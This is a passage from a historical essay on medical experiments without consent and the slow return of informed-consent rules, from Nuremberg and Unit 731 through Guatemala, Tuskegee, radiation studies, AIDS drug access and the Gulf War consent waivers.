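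The committee did its work after its chairman came home, and concluded that all the Stateville prisoners had volunteered without any coercion. JAMA published the report, and supporters of experiments on prisoners relied on it. But the chairman had already told a court what he thought of the research, so the committee's work can hardly count as independent review. Its finding is also hard to reconcile with the governor's promise of special consideration for the wartime volunteers, which gave prisoners reason to think that turning down a later study would lose them a chance of release.

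### The Nuremberg Code and the verdicts

On 19 August 1947 the judges began to read their judgment. It contained ten principles for permissible experiments, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The judges took much of the wording from Ivy and from Leo Alexander, an American psychiatrist who advised the prosecution.

The first and longest principle requires consent from subjects who have the legal capacity to give it and are free of force, fraud and any other coercion. They must also know the experiment's purpose, length and methods, and the hazards they can reasonably expect. Everyone who starts, directs or carries out the experiment has a personal duty to ensure that consent meets these conditions, and cannot delegate that duty. Under the remaining principles, the experiment must be likely to produce useful results that researchers cannot get another way, and it must build on animal studies.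 Qualified scientists must run it, avoid unnecessary suffering, and stop if they have reason to expect injury or death.

*Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) points out that the judges went beyond their advisers by giving subjects the right to end their participation. Ivy had conceded that someone already infected with malaria might not be able to use such a right. The Stateville malaria experiments might therefore have failed a strict reading of this requirement.

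None of the ten principles makes an exception for war or national emergency. The judges had listened to arguments for such an exception for months, so they can hardly have left it out by accident. They allowed for the importance of the research only in the sixth principle, under which the risk must never exceed what the humanitarian importance of the problem warrants. A grave threat can therefore justify exposing people to more danger, but only if they consent. The Code's one exception is for experiments likely to kill or disable, which the judges would "perhaps" allow if the doctors in charge were also subjects.

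The Code had weaknesses that would matter later. It did not require independent review, so researchers still judged for themselves whether a subject's consent was good enough, and no government was obliged to enforce it. Its place in the judgment was also uncertain. According to an account by the courts of Washington State, whose chief justice presided at the trial, none of the specific findings against the defendants mentions the Code.

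The judges convicted 16 defendants and acquitted seven. They sentenced seven to death, including Brandt and Gebhardt, and nine to prison, five of them for life. None of the nine served a full sentence, and many went on to distinguished careers in West Germany, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Dilemmas of Experimenting on People* (1997).

### The bargain over Unit 731

Eighteen days before the judgment, American officials were circulating a report that favoured letting another group of medical experimenters, the staff of Unit 731, go free. The military doctor Shiro Ishii ran the unit, which was the Japanese army's germ warfare unit, from a compound near Harbin in occupied China. Its staff infected captives with plague, cholera and other diseases and dissected some of them alive. In *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, Tsuneishi uses Japanese military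 records to document 850 deaths up to 1943. Historians usually estimate about 3,000 in all, according to The Japan Times' *U.S. paid Unit 731 members for data* (2005). The unit also attacked Chinese cities with germs.

In July 1947, Charles Willoughby, the head of intelligence for the occupation of Japan, wrote two memoranda on what the United States had obtained from the Japanese scientists. *The United States and the Japanese Mengele* (Reed, 2006) sets out their contents. Willoughby's list included a complete report on germ warfare against people, field trials on Chinese victims and a summary of the human experiments. In return, his staff had given the scientists cash, food, gifts and entertainment and paid their hotel bills. He put the total at no more than 200,000 yen, which he called "a mere pittance" for 20 years of research.

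The scientists also received immunity from prosecution. Allied investigators in Tokyo had collected detailed statements about the experiments from former members of the unit, but the judges at the war crimes tribunal there never heard this evidence. The Dutch judge B.V.A. Röling learned the truth decades later and wrote that it was "a bitter experience".

American officials recorded their reasons at the time. *Devil's deal stole justice from dead*, a 2022 article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quotes an intelligence report of 1 August 1947 that circulated in a committee of the State, War and Navy departments. The report concluded that the data were "of such importance to national security as to far outweigh" the value of prosecution. Lederer adds that a trial would have helped the Soviet Union learn what the Americans now knew, and would have revealed to the American public that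 its government had bargained with these men.

This was also a necessity argument, and nobody outside the government could test it. Willoughby was complaining about limits on his budget when he praised the data, so he had a motive to rate them highly. In one respect the decision was less grave than the decisions judged at Nuremberg, because the victims were already dead and prosecution could not have saved them. But American officials rewarded the men who had killed them, and by keeping the bargain secret they made it harder for the families to learn what had happened or seek redress. Bradley argues that the Nuremberg defendants' comparison with the Allies would have been far stronger if they had known about the deal. It would certainly have embarrassed the prosecution, but it would not have made the defendants innocent.

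The Soviet Union tried 12 men from the Japanese programme at Khabarovsk in 1949 and sentenced them to terms of up to 25 years. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation, dismissed the trial as communist propaganda. Ishii died at home in 1959, and his former colleagues rose to prominent positions in Japanese medicine.

Japan has acknowledged little since. In 2002 a Japanese court accepted that the unit's aircraft had dropped plague-carrying fleas and infected people, but it rejected a compensation claim by 180 Chinese victims and relatives. In 2006 a foreign ministry spokesman said the government had no materials describing the unit's activities, but would accept them as historical fact if it found any. Le Monde's *In Japan, newly released archives reveal the scale of human experimentation* reports that Japanese archives have since released further evidence.

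### Why American researchers thought the Code did not concern them

*The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996) argues from the text of the judgment that the judges wrote the Code with ordinary research at medical institutions in mind, as well as Nazi experiments. Few American investigators understood it that way. When ACHRE interviewed a number of them in 1995, most had no vivid memory of the trial. Lederer mentions one exception, the radiologist Herbert Abrams, who remembered that the trial had affected everyone doing clinical research around him. He had been training at Montefiore Hospital in the Bronx, where some of the doctors were Jewish refugees from Germany.

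Moreno (1997), in *Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics*, explains why most doctors felt differently. The Nazi experiments seemed too extreme to be relevant to conscientious scientists, and the camps were far crueller than any hospital or ordinary prison. Doctors also believed the Hippocratic tradition was enough for the profession to police itself. Jay Katz, a psychiatrist and law professor at Yale, described the prevailing view of the Code as "a good code for barbarians but an unnecessary code for ordinary physicians".

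The prosecution had made it easier for American doctors to take the verdict as a judgment on Nazism that had little to do with their profession. Marrus criticises it for blaming the crimes on Nazi doctrine while largely ignoring how well established racist and eugenic ideas already were in German medicine. The prosecution also said little about the forced sterilisation of some 400,000 people, which ordinary German doctors had carried out openly and under a law.

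Some had a more practical objection. If the subject's own consent was always essential, nobody could test a vaccine on small children or study treatments for patients too ill to decide for themselves. The Code had no provision for a parent or guardian to consent on their behalf. Adding one would have filled this gap without giving up the rule for competent adults.

Ivy had also told the court that responsible researchers already followed these rules, and the judges repeated this claim in their judgment, so American doctors who believed it had no reason to change their practices.

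## Why consent took a generation to return, 1946 to 1995

In June 1947, the month Ivy gave that testimony, the US Public Health Service was infecting Guatemalan soldiers with gonorrhoea without their consent. John Cutler was in charge. He had run the wartime study at Terre Haute, where the men had signed a detailed consent form, so he knew what researchers were supposed to do.

### From Terre Haute to Guatemala

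When the wartime research office wound down, the Public Health Service took over its medical contracts, copied its panels of expert reviewers, and took on many of its advisers. Cassius Van Slyke, a co-author of the Terre Haute results, ran the new grants office. The National Research Council's penicillin panel became the Syphilis Study Section, with Joseph Moore as chairman. At its first meeting, in February 1946, the section approved a plan to infect "human volunteers" in Guatemala with syphilis. The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues lists John Mahoney, whose laboratory would do the work, among the section's twelve members. Surgeon General Thomas Parran gave final approval. He had supported the Terre Haute study on condition that the subjects were volunteers.

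The researchers wanted to continue their work from Indiana, where they had never found a reliable way to infect people. Juan Funes, a Guatemalan doctor on a fellowship at Mahoney's laboratory, suggested his own country, where sex work was legal and he supervised the main clinic where sex workers had to report for inspection. Prisoners there could have sex with infected women and then test a chemical wash that might replace the messy treatments soldiers disliked. The researchers originally planned to pay prisoners to volunteer, but Cutler's team dropped that idea, and the commission found no evidence that anyone in the experiments consented.

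Between February 1947 and October 1948, the team exposed 1,308 people to syphilis, gonorrhoea or chancroid, a bacterial disease that causes genital ulcers. They were soldiers, prisoners, psychiatric patients and sex workers, and only 678 of them are recorded as receiving any treatment. Doctors infected sex workers by rubbing pus into the cervix. One of these women then had sex with eight soldiers in 71 minutes. Only five of 138 exposures to gonorrhoea through sex led to infection. The team also infected men directly, sometimes by pushing a cotton-wrapped toothpick into the urethra and rubbing hard enough to cause pain.

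At the psychiatric hospital, the researchers injected syphilis bacteria into the fluid at the base of the skull in women with severe epilepsy. Cutler later wrote that the team had hoped the shock might help them. One patient lost the use of her legs for more than two months. His records note 83 deaths during the experiments, but it is unclear whether the experiments caused any of them. The team also took blood from 1,384 children, and spinal fluid from some of them, to check the accuracy of syphilis tests.

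Joseph Spoto, a Public Health Service doctor who had made the local arrangements, told Cutler that he didn't need to explain anything to the Indian prisoners because they were "only confused by explanations". When Cutler proposed in June 1947 to approach prisoners openly, Mahoney replied that the budget could cover almost any fee for volunteers.

The researchers' letters show that they knew how others would judge them. In April 1947 the science editor of *The New York Times* wrote that it was "ethically impossible" to inject people with syphilis to find out whether penicillin would prevent it. Cutler mentioned the article to Mahoney and asked him to keep the work among people "who can be trusted not to talk". A colleague told Cutler that Parran had said, with a merry twinkle in his eye, "you know, we couldn't do such an experiment in this country". Mahoney resisted a proposal for an advisory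 group of leading scientists, and in 1948 he decided against seeking a second grant, partly because it would have required a progress report.

Therefore, neither ignorance nor necessity excuses what the team did. The commission rejected a national security defence because the country was at peace. Venereal disease still caused great suffering, but the US Army had been treating syphilis with penicillin since 1944, so the search for a better wash could have waited until the team found volunteers.

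Cutler never published the results of the infections. From 1951 to 1954 he was a lead researcher on the Tuskegee study, and in 1955 he supervised a syphilis study on prisoners at Sing Sing in New York. He gave his Guatemala papers to the University of Pittsburgh in 1990. The historian Susan Reverby came across them in 2003, the year he died, and the public learned of the experiments in 2010.

### The plutonium injections

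The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had begun experimenting on hospital patients in the last months of the war. According to the Nuclear Museum, doctors injected 18 people with plutonium between April 1945 and July 1947, six with uranium, five with polonium and at least one with americium. The first person to receive plutonium, Ebb Cade, was a construction worker in hospital at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with broken bones from a car crash.

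Moss and Eckhardt explain in *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments* that the scientists wanted to protect the workers who made plutonium parts for the bombs. If the scientists knew how much of a dose left the body in urine and faeces, they could estimate how much a worker had absorbed and take him off the job in time. This was a good reason to do the research, but not to keep patients uninformed. Most of the injections also took place after Japan had surrendered.

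The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the project in January 1947 and soon had to decide whether to release a report on two of the patients. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* quotes a declassification officer who thought the doctors had probably obtained consent but could find no statement that they had. The officer feared "a devastating lawsuit" and bad publicity. Officials kept the report secret for those reasons, although the directors of the biology and health divisions at one of the commission's laboratories thought releasing it would not endanger the national interest.

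The same discovery led the commission to write consent rules. In a letter in April 1947, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that an experiment have some prospect of helping the patient, and that two doctors certify in writing that the patient had understood the explanation and agreed. A second letter, in November, called for "informed consent in writing". The 17 plutonium injections given before the April letter had met neither condition. The eighteenth patient, Elmer Allen, was injected in July. His doctors recorded that he had agreed, but nobody expected the plutonium to help him.

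Officials then used the rules to decide which experiments to keep secret. They could declassify only those that had met the conditions, so the patients with the strongest grounds for complaint were the least likely to find out. According to a May 1947 memo quoted by the US Department of Energy (DOE), staff at first applied the ban even to routine checks on plant workers. An army colonel told them it needed to cover only experiments in which someone had deliberately put material into a person's body.

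Safety rules for plutonium workers came to depend on the data from the injections. ACHRE notes that scientists began preparing the full report in 1950 but that it was not available to the public until 1971.

Radiation research on people with little power to refuse continued for decades. Between 1946 and 1953, scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave boys at the Fernald state school small amounts of radioactive iron or calcium with their breakfast cereal. The school wrote to parents about a special diet but did not mention radiation. In Cincinnati, from 1960 to 1971, doctors gave about 90 cancer patients whole-body radiation and used Pentagon money to study how a similar dose might affect soldiers. They did not use written consent forms until 1965. Two researchers irradiated the testicles of 131 prisoners in Oregon and Washington between 1963 and the early 1970s. The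 prisoners signed forms and received payment, but the early forms contained little or no information about cancer.

### A secret order to obtain consent

On 26 February 1953, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson (no relation to Carroll Wilson) adopted the Nuremberg Code for American military research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. He also required subjects to consent in writing before a witness and prohibited experiments on prisoners of war. He classified the order as top secret, and a stamp on the surviving text of the *Wilson Memorandum* shows that it remained classified until August 1975.

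The order restricted experiments on people, but its last paragraph also authorised the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force to conduct them within the limits it set. Wilson sent copies to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Research and Development Board, but the order was top secret, and many of the doctors who would carry out such experiments had no access to top-secret papers. Soldiers were not allowed to read it either, so they could hardly demand the rights it gave them.

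Some military advisers had opposed any written policy. In 1952, a Pentagon committee on medical science argued that researchers already followed an unwritten code, and that writing one down would draw attention to the legal side of human experiments. The Army later put similar principles into an unclassified statement in 1954 and a public regulation in 1962, so secrecy cannot explain every later breach.

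In one of the best-known breaches, researchers secretly gave LSD to James Stanley, an Army sergeant who had volunteered in 1958 to test protective clothing and gas masks. He found out in 1975, when the Army wrote to ask him to join a follow-up study, and he sued. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a serviceman could not claim damages for an injury connected with his service. The dissents, which ACHRE discusses, invoked the Nuremberg Code.

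Britain was testing nerve agents on its servicemen at Porton Down, a chemical warfare laboratory in Wiltshire. On 6 May 1953, ten weeks after Wilson signed his order, Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old airman, put on a gas mask and walked into a sealed chamber there. The Independent's *Inquest opens into 1953 Porton Down death* (2004) reports that he had 20 drops of sarin on a piece of cloth on his arm. After 23 minutes he told the others he felt "pretty queer", and he died soon afterwards. His family maintain he thought he was helping to find a cure for the common cold.

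A closed inquest that year recorded a verdict of misadventure. Wiltshire police began investigating the Porton Down tests in 1999, and their findings led to a second inquest. According to the University of Kent's *Cold War at Porton Down*, the jury heard 64 days of evidence and decided in November 2004 that the state had killed Maddison unlawfully. The Ministry of Defence challenged the verdict, then settled with the family in February 2006 and accepted that it had been grossly negligent. LCCSA's *In the Media*, a press digest from a London solicitors' association, gives the compensation as £100,000.

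Veterans were angry about one term of the deal. The Independent's *MoD reaches deal on nerve gas death* reports that the government successfully argued that there was too little evidence to show that Maddison had not consented. This was hard to disprove after half a century, and the ministry's own secrecy had helped to create the lack of evidence. Prosecutors charged no one. In January 2008 the ministry apologised to 360 other Porton Down veterans and paid them a total of £3 million.

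### What brought consent back

Doctors outside the weapons programmes also conducted unethical research, though they were not under secret orders. In June 1966 Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, published *Ethics and Clinical Research* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He described 22 studies he considered unethical, most of them from leading hospitals, universities and government institutions. In one, doctors withheld penicillin from servicemen with throat infections, and some of the men developed rheumatic fever. In another, researchers injected live cancer cells into elderly patients in Brooklyn and told them only that they were receiving "some cells".

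Beecher's article made it much harder to believe that only Nazis needed rules, but its direct effect on the rules was limited. In February, four months before it appeared, the Public Health Service had announced that any institution it funded must have a committee review each project's risks and its method of obtaining consent. The scandal over the cancer cells, which broke in 1964, had more to do with that decision. The article did help build support for stricter enforcement, and in August the Food and Drug Administration narrowed the circumstances in which doctors could test new drugs without consent.

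Beecher had little faith in rules. He thought fully informed consent was often impossible to obtain and that a conscientious investigator protected patients better than consent did. A few years earlier, when the Army put principles based on the Nuremberg Code into its research contracts, he had helped Harvard persuade the Army to treat them as guidelines.

The 1966 policy did not protect the men in the Tuskegee study, because it covered research that the Public Health Service paid others to do and not its own. Later that year Peter Buxtun, who traced venereal disease cases for the Service in San Francisco, wrote to his superiors objecting to the study. In 1969 a panel made up almost entirely of doctors reviewed the study and advised the government to continue it. Buxtun eventually gave his documents to a reporter, and on 25 July 1972 the Associated Press published Jean Heller's account of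 some 400 Black men with syphilis whom government doctors had left untreated long after penicillin became available. The government ended the study within months and later provided medical care for the survivors.

The doctors on the 1969 panel knew the essential facts but did not help the men, just as Moore's subcommittee had not helped the prisoners at Terre Haute. The public reacted very differently when it learned the same facts in 1972. Senate hearings followed, and Congress passed the National Research Act in July 1974.

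The Act gave independent review a basis in law. Any institution that applied for Public Health Service research money now needed a review board, and the government could withhold funds if it did not have one. The German guidelines of 1931 had carried no such penalty. That May, the health department had issued regulations requiring review and informed consent in all research it funded. The boards were only partly independent, because most of their members usually worked for the institution whose research they were judging.

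The Act also created a national commission to work out the principles behind the rules. Its *Belmont Report*, published in 1979, named respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In practice, a review board had to ask whether subjects had given informed consent, whether the likely benefits justified the risks, and whether researchers had chosen their subjects fairly. The question about fairness was the newest, since the Nuremberg Code had no rule against using poor or confined people merely because they were easy to recruit, as researchers had done at Tuskegee, Stateville and Fernald. The report had no legal force, but the health department drew on it when rewriting its regulations in 1981.

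The commission dealt with prisons separately, and in 1978 the health department restricted the prison research it funded to four categories: studies of crime and imprisonment, of prisons as institutions, of conditions that particularly affect prisoners, and of treatments likely to benefit the subjects themselves. These categories excluded experiments like those at Stateville. A review board also had to include a prisoner or someone able to represent prisoners.

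In 1991 most federal agencies that paid for human research adopted a common set of rules on consent and review. By then the norm had returned in federally funded research and was stronger than before the war. Privately funded work could still fall outside the rules unless it involved a product that needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

### Secrecy or disagreement

A congressional subcommittee described the plutonium injections in a 1986 report, but few people noticed. In 1993 Eileen Welsome of *The Albuquerque Tribune* named several of the patients and told their stories. President Bill Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in January 1994, with the bioethicist Ruth Faden as its chair, and ordered federal agencies to search their files. This gave outsiders access to papers that agencies had kept classified for decades. The American Institute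 of Physics noted in its summary that many records had been lost or destroyed, but that the committee praised officials for trying to make the rest available.

According to the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, the committee found no government policy between 1944 and 1974 that allowed researchers to forgo consent for national security reasons. Officials had, however, concealed some experiments because they feared embarrassment and lawsuits. The Cold War experiments were an unusual emergency suspension because researchers acted as though the emergency had lifted the duty to ask for consent, but no one in authority had openly lifted it or set a date for restoring it.

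Secrecy delayed the recovery because patients could not object to injections they did not know about, and contractors could not follow an order they had never seen. But secrecy was probably not the main cause, since research done in the open was not much better. Government doctors wrote about Tuskegee in medical journals for decades, and Beecher took most of his examples from published articles. The Nuremberg Code was also public from the day the judges read it out.

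The other explanation is that doctors never accepted the rule. The findings of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments suggest that this was true for research on patients but not for research on healthy people. As early as 1944, researchers conventionally asked healthy subjects for consent, but they generally did not ask patients, even when the experiment offered them no benefit. Doctors were used to deciding what was best for the sick, and many assumed the same authority in research that had nothing to do with treatment.

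This accounts for more of the delay than secrecy does. It explains why Beecher could find so many examples in respectable journals, and why the doctors on the 1969 panel let the Tuskegee study continue. It does not explain Guatemala, where many of the subjects were healthy and the researchers knew they should have asked. They broke a rule their profession accepted, and secrecy let them get away with it.

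### Apologies and compensation

Secrecy did more damage to the victims' chances of redress. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments recommended compensation where officials had hidden information to avoid embarrassment or legal liability, or where an experiment with no prospect of medical benefit had caused physical injury. President Clinton apologised on behalf of the government when he received the committee's report in October 1995. The following year the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people injected with plutonium or uranium. Most of the other subjects of radiation experiments received no federal payment. The Tuskegee survivors and the families of the dead had won a settlement of about $10 million in 1974, but they received no presidential apology until 1997.

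The Guatemalans received their apology in October 2010, when President Barack Obama telephoned President Álvaro Colom. Lombardo's *Victims Again* follows their attempts to obtain compensation. A federal court dismissed their suit against the United States in 2012 because the law shields the government from such claims. In 2015 they sued Johns Hopkins University, the Rockefeller Foundation and the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb for $1 billion, arguing that all three had links to the experiments or the people who approved them. During the nine-year case, a former school director admitted that she had no records to support the certificates she had signed for plaintiffs, and the plaintiffs' lawyers withdrew a medical expert who had given false testimony. Some plaintiffs travelled for up to five hours by bus for syphilis tests and testified that nobody told them the results.

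An appeal court ended the case in March 2024, after finding that the Rockefeller Foundation, the last remaining defendant, had not controlled the officials involved. In 2012, the US health department had promised $1.8 million for disease prevention in Guatemala and training in research ethics. Lombardo found no record that this money, or any compensation for the victims' families, reached Guatemala.

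## Writing exceptions into law: AIDS drugs, the Gulf War and emergency authorization

While federal agencies were agreeing on common rules for consent and review, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced two requests to relax its own rules. People with AIDS wanted access to drugs not yet proven to work, and the Defense Department wanted to give soldiers unapproved drugs without their consent. The FDA granted both requests through published rules, so outsiders could read the conditions and later check whether they were met.

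### Patients who asked for weaker rules

Doctors could already get unapproved drugs for desperately ill patients, and from 1962 until the early 1980s they mostly did so by telephone. Nichols (1991), in *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS*, lists what the FDA's medical officers needed: a manufacturer willing to supply the drug, a doctor willing to prescribe it, a patient who gave informed consent, and some reason to think the treatment was not a fraud or a poison. This worked for patients whose doctors knew which drugs were in trials, but it was unsuited to supplying the large numbers of patients in an epidemic. By 1980 a new drug took about ten years to go from laboratory to pharmacy, and many people with AIDS could not expect to live that long.

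The first AIDS drug, AZT, arrived much sooner. In September 1986 an independent board stopped a trial after seven months because 19 of the 137 patients on a placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. The FDA approved the drug in March 1987 without the large final trial it normally expected. On 11 October 1988 about 1,500 activists gathered at the agency's headquarters to demand faster action on other drugs, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. That month the FDA announced that drugs for life-threatening diseases could skip the final trial if earlier trials showed they improved survival or prevented irreversible harm.

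Some patient advocates were already uneasy. In the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs*, Jeff Levi of the National Gay and Lesbian Task Force warned that the FDA would have little control over a drug once it was on the market. His organisation wanted the agency to expand a programme that gave patients drugs that were still being tested.

A version of that idea, called the parallel track, began with the drug ddI in 1989. Patients who could not join a trial and had no other treatment could take ddI while the trials went on. In March 1990 newspapers reported that these patients were dying at a much higher rate than those in the trials. Officials and the manufacturer attributed most or all of the difference to how sick the patients had been at the start. They were probably right, but the programme had no comparison group to test this. Harrington (1996) writes in *Access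 Versus Answers* that 16,000 people took ddI this way. He argues that a larger trial could have shown within six months, instead of three years, that the drug helped.

In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval. It let a company sell a drug that improved a surrogate marker, a laboratory measurement reasonably likely to predict that patients would live longer or feel better. For AIDS drugs, the marker was usually the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The company had to promise a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefited.

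The weakness of this bargain was that once a drug was on sale, its maker had little to gain from a trial that might show it did not work. The first drug approved under the new rules was ddC, and Harrington reports that its manufacturer, Roche, never carried out the studies it had promised. In 1993 another trial found that adding ddC to AZT did not help patients who had already been taking AZT.

Harrington was an activist with the Treatment Action Group, which had fought for faster access and then changed its position. "There are standards for a reason," his colleague Spencer Cox admitted in Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty*. In June 1994 the group and its allies asked the FDA not to invite an accelerated application for another Roche drug, saquinavir, which fewer than 300 people had taken, none for as long as six months. Other activists accused them of trying to destroy accelerated approval.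 But Roche doubled the size of one of its main trials to 3,000 patients, and Abbott used the group's design for a trial of its drug ritonavir. In that trial, ritonavir halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS.

Harrington was defending his own campaign, but veterans of the protest group ACT UP give a similar account in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*. The AZT and ritonavir results support this account. When a disease kills quickly, a well-designed trial can also show quickly whether a drug saves lives, so urgency is a weaker reason to skip the trial than it seems.

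Companies have continued to finish confirmatory trials late. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted since 1992 still had incomplete trials, and that about a third of those were past their planned completion dates. In JAMA in 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported that confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 43% of 46 cancer drug uses that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. Congress did not strengthen companies' obligations until December 2022, 30 years after the first of these approvals, when it let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approved a drug and made it easier to withdraw approval if the trial failed.

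Unlike most research subjects in earlier emergencies, AIDS patients were asking to take the risk themselves, and they still had to give informed consent. But they were also deciding for later patients, who would have to choose among expensive and toxic drugs without knowing which worked. Harrington thought the most vocal activists, who were well informed and had good doctors, did not speak for most people with HIV.

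### The Gulf War waiver

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. It had already used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population, and the Defense Department wanted to protect American troops with two unapproved products. Pyridostigmine bromide, taken before exposure to nerve gas, makes the standard antidotes more effective. Doctors had long prescribed it at much higher doses for myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease. The other product, botulinum toxoid, was a vaccine against botulism that some laboratory workers had been taking for over 20 years. Nobody could ethically expose volunteers to nerve gas or botulinum toxin to test whether the products worked.

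The FDA had not approved them for this purpose, so the law required consent from everyone who took them. The agency allowed one exception, for a patient in mortal danger who could not communicate, if there was no time to reach a legal representative and no approved treatment was as likely to save the patient's life. Healthy soldiers did not qualify, and the department asked the FDA for an exception. Rettig (2000), in *The History of the Interim Rule*, points out that the department could instead have argued that civilian drug law did not apply to the defence of troops. Perhaps it wanted a civilian agency to endorse the decision.

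A law first passed in 1972, prompted by Tuskegee and other abuses, also barred the department from paying for research on people without consent. The department's lawyers argued that giving these drugs to protect soldiers was treatment, not research.

Enrique Mendez, the assistant secretary of defense for health affairs, made the ethical case in a letter that the FDA reprinted in *Informed Consent for Human Drugs and Biologics* (1990). He wrote that the department believed in consent in peacetime, but that "military combat is different". Mendez argued that commanders could not excuse a soldier from a mission for refusing protection, and that sending him into danger without it would be indefensible. A soldier disabled by gas would also endanger the rest of his unit.

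This was a stronger necessity argument than the ones at Nuremberg, because the drugs were meant to protect the people who took them from a danger they would face anyway. But it depended on the drugs working, and the only evidence that pyridostigmine worked against nerve gas came from animals. Mendez's objection to asking soldiers for consent was also that some might refuse, not that asking them was impossible.

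The FDA issued its rule on 21 December 1990, with immediate effect. It allowed the commissioner to waive consent for a particular product in a particular military operation. The department had to show that no satisfactory alternative existed and that withholding the product would be against the soldiers' interests. A review board, which could be the department's own, had to agree. The commissioner also had to consider what soldiers would hear about the risks and benefits. Each waiver ended when the operation did, or after a year unless the department renewed it. By 8 January 1991, about a week before the air war began, the commissioner, David Kessler, had granted waivers for both products.

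A soldier in Saudi Arabia, using the name John Doe, sued on 11 January. A district judge dismissed the case within three weeks, mainly because he thought courts should not review what he considered a military decision. The appeal court, in *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991), did review the rule, but upheld it that July. Doe argued that Congress had allowed exceptions only where consent was "not feasible", which he took to mean that the patient was unable to give it. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg found the phrase ambiguous enough to cover consent that was impracticable to obtain in combat, and deferred to the FDA.

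The government had also argued that the case was moot because the war was over. Ginsburg answered that the rule was still in force, and that future waivers might begin without public notice and end before a court could rule on them. Clarence Thomas, then a judge on the same court, dissented on this point. The court judged the rule as written, before what had happened in the Gulf was widely known.

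### What happened to the conditions

More than 250,000 service members took pyridostigmine. In one army corps, about half of the soldiers who took it had side effects, which most found tolerable. Kessler had granted the waiver partly because the Defense Department agreed to give all military personnel information about the drug. In its *Letter from Department of Health and Human Services to Edward D. Martin* (1997), the FDA concluded that the Defense Department had not done so. In a Defense Department survey of service members, 47% of respondents said they had received inadequate information. The department said it had had only a week or two to distribute leaflets to hundreds of thousands of troops.

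The department was also supposed to collect reports of harm. It sent a questionnaire to the commanders of 42 army medical units after the war, and 23 replied. The question about how many people they were responsible for was so unclear that most counted only their own medical staff.

The botulinum vaccine undermined the case for the waiver more directly. The army had too little for everyone, so the command in the Gulf decided to let soldiers decline it, apparently without telling the Pentagon until the fighting had stopped. Brigadier General Robert Belihar, the command's chief surgeon, later said it made little sense to force a scarce vaccine on people. Consent was therefore feasible, at least for this product. But the department later could not produce the signed forms, and some soldiers may have received the vaccine under the original compulsory plan.

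About 8,000 people received the vaccine. The list of vaccinated units was secret because it might have revealed the plan of attack, so medics did not record the vaccine in soldiers' permanent records. After the war, many veterans developed illnesses that doctors struggled to explain, and some researchers suspected that pyridostigmine or the vaccine had contributed. The evidence is disputed, and poor records made the dispute harder to settle. A presidential committee concluded in 1996 that there was little chance of ever reliably establishing who had received which product.

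The department promised to do better. In Bosnia in 1996, it asked soldiers for consent before giving them an unapproved vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection. But staff worked from a briefing that called the vaccine "very safe" and left out the possible risks. The permanent files of 141 of the 588 recipients had no record of the vaccination. The FDA told the department that after such failures it had no confidence the military could meet its obligations. Because the military also failed to keep proper records in peacekeeping, the shortage of time in 1991 is a less convincing excuse for its poor records in the Gulf War.

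In his *Statement on Petition to Repeal DOD/FDA Regulation*, Sidney Wolfe of the campaign group Public Citizen called on the FDA to end the waivers and consider sanctions. The agency asked for public comments in 1997. Of the 134 replies, 119 urged it to revoke the rule, according to its *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999). Only two supported keeping the rule as it was, one of them from the Defense Department.

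In October 1998, Congress reserved such waivers to the President. A year later the FDA replaced its 1990 rule with stricter criteria. *Executive Order 13139* (Clinton, 1999) required the defense secretary to make any request personally and to estimate how likely an attack was. The FDA had to assess the evidence and certify whether the request met the criteria. If the President agreed, the Defense Department had to train the staff who would give the drug, explain it to the recipients, track its effects and publish a notice as soon as secrecy allowed. A waiver could last at most a year unless it was renewed.

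These conditions addressed most of the failures in the Gulf, and someone far more senior must now make the decision than in 1990. But Congress had also added a new ground for a waiver, that obtaining consent was not in the interests of national security. It has since removed the older grounds, that consent was not feasible or was against the soldier's interests. *The Intersection of FDA Regulations and DoW Operations* (Hunnicutt, 2026) quotes the current law, under which national security is the only ground left. Under Clinton's order, the President must still consider the FDA's criteria, but the statute no longer makes the decision depend on the soldier's interests.

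### Emergency research on patients who cannot consent

The exception for patients who could not communicate had let doctors try an unapproved treatment on one person in danger. It was not designed for trials that enrolled hundreds of unconscious people and randomly assigned their treatments. Yet without such trials, doctors would have to keep treating cardiac arrest and severe injuries with methods that nobody had properly tested.

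In 1996 the FDA allowed emergency research without consent under strict conditions. Patients must have a life-threatening condition for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and taking part must offer them some prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must be unable to get their consent in time or to identify them beforehand, and the research must be impractical without the exception. Researchers must also try to reach a relative or legal representative while the treatment could still work, and give that person a chance to object.

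The rule also requires researchers to consult the communities where the trial will take place, and to tell the public about it before it starts and after it ends. An independent committee must monitor the results. These requirements give outsiders a chance to object before anyone is hurt, a safeguard the soldiers in the Gulf did not have. They do not amount to consent, because people at a public meeting cannot agree to an experiment on behalf of someone who has never heard of it.

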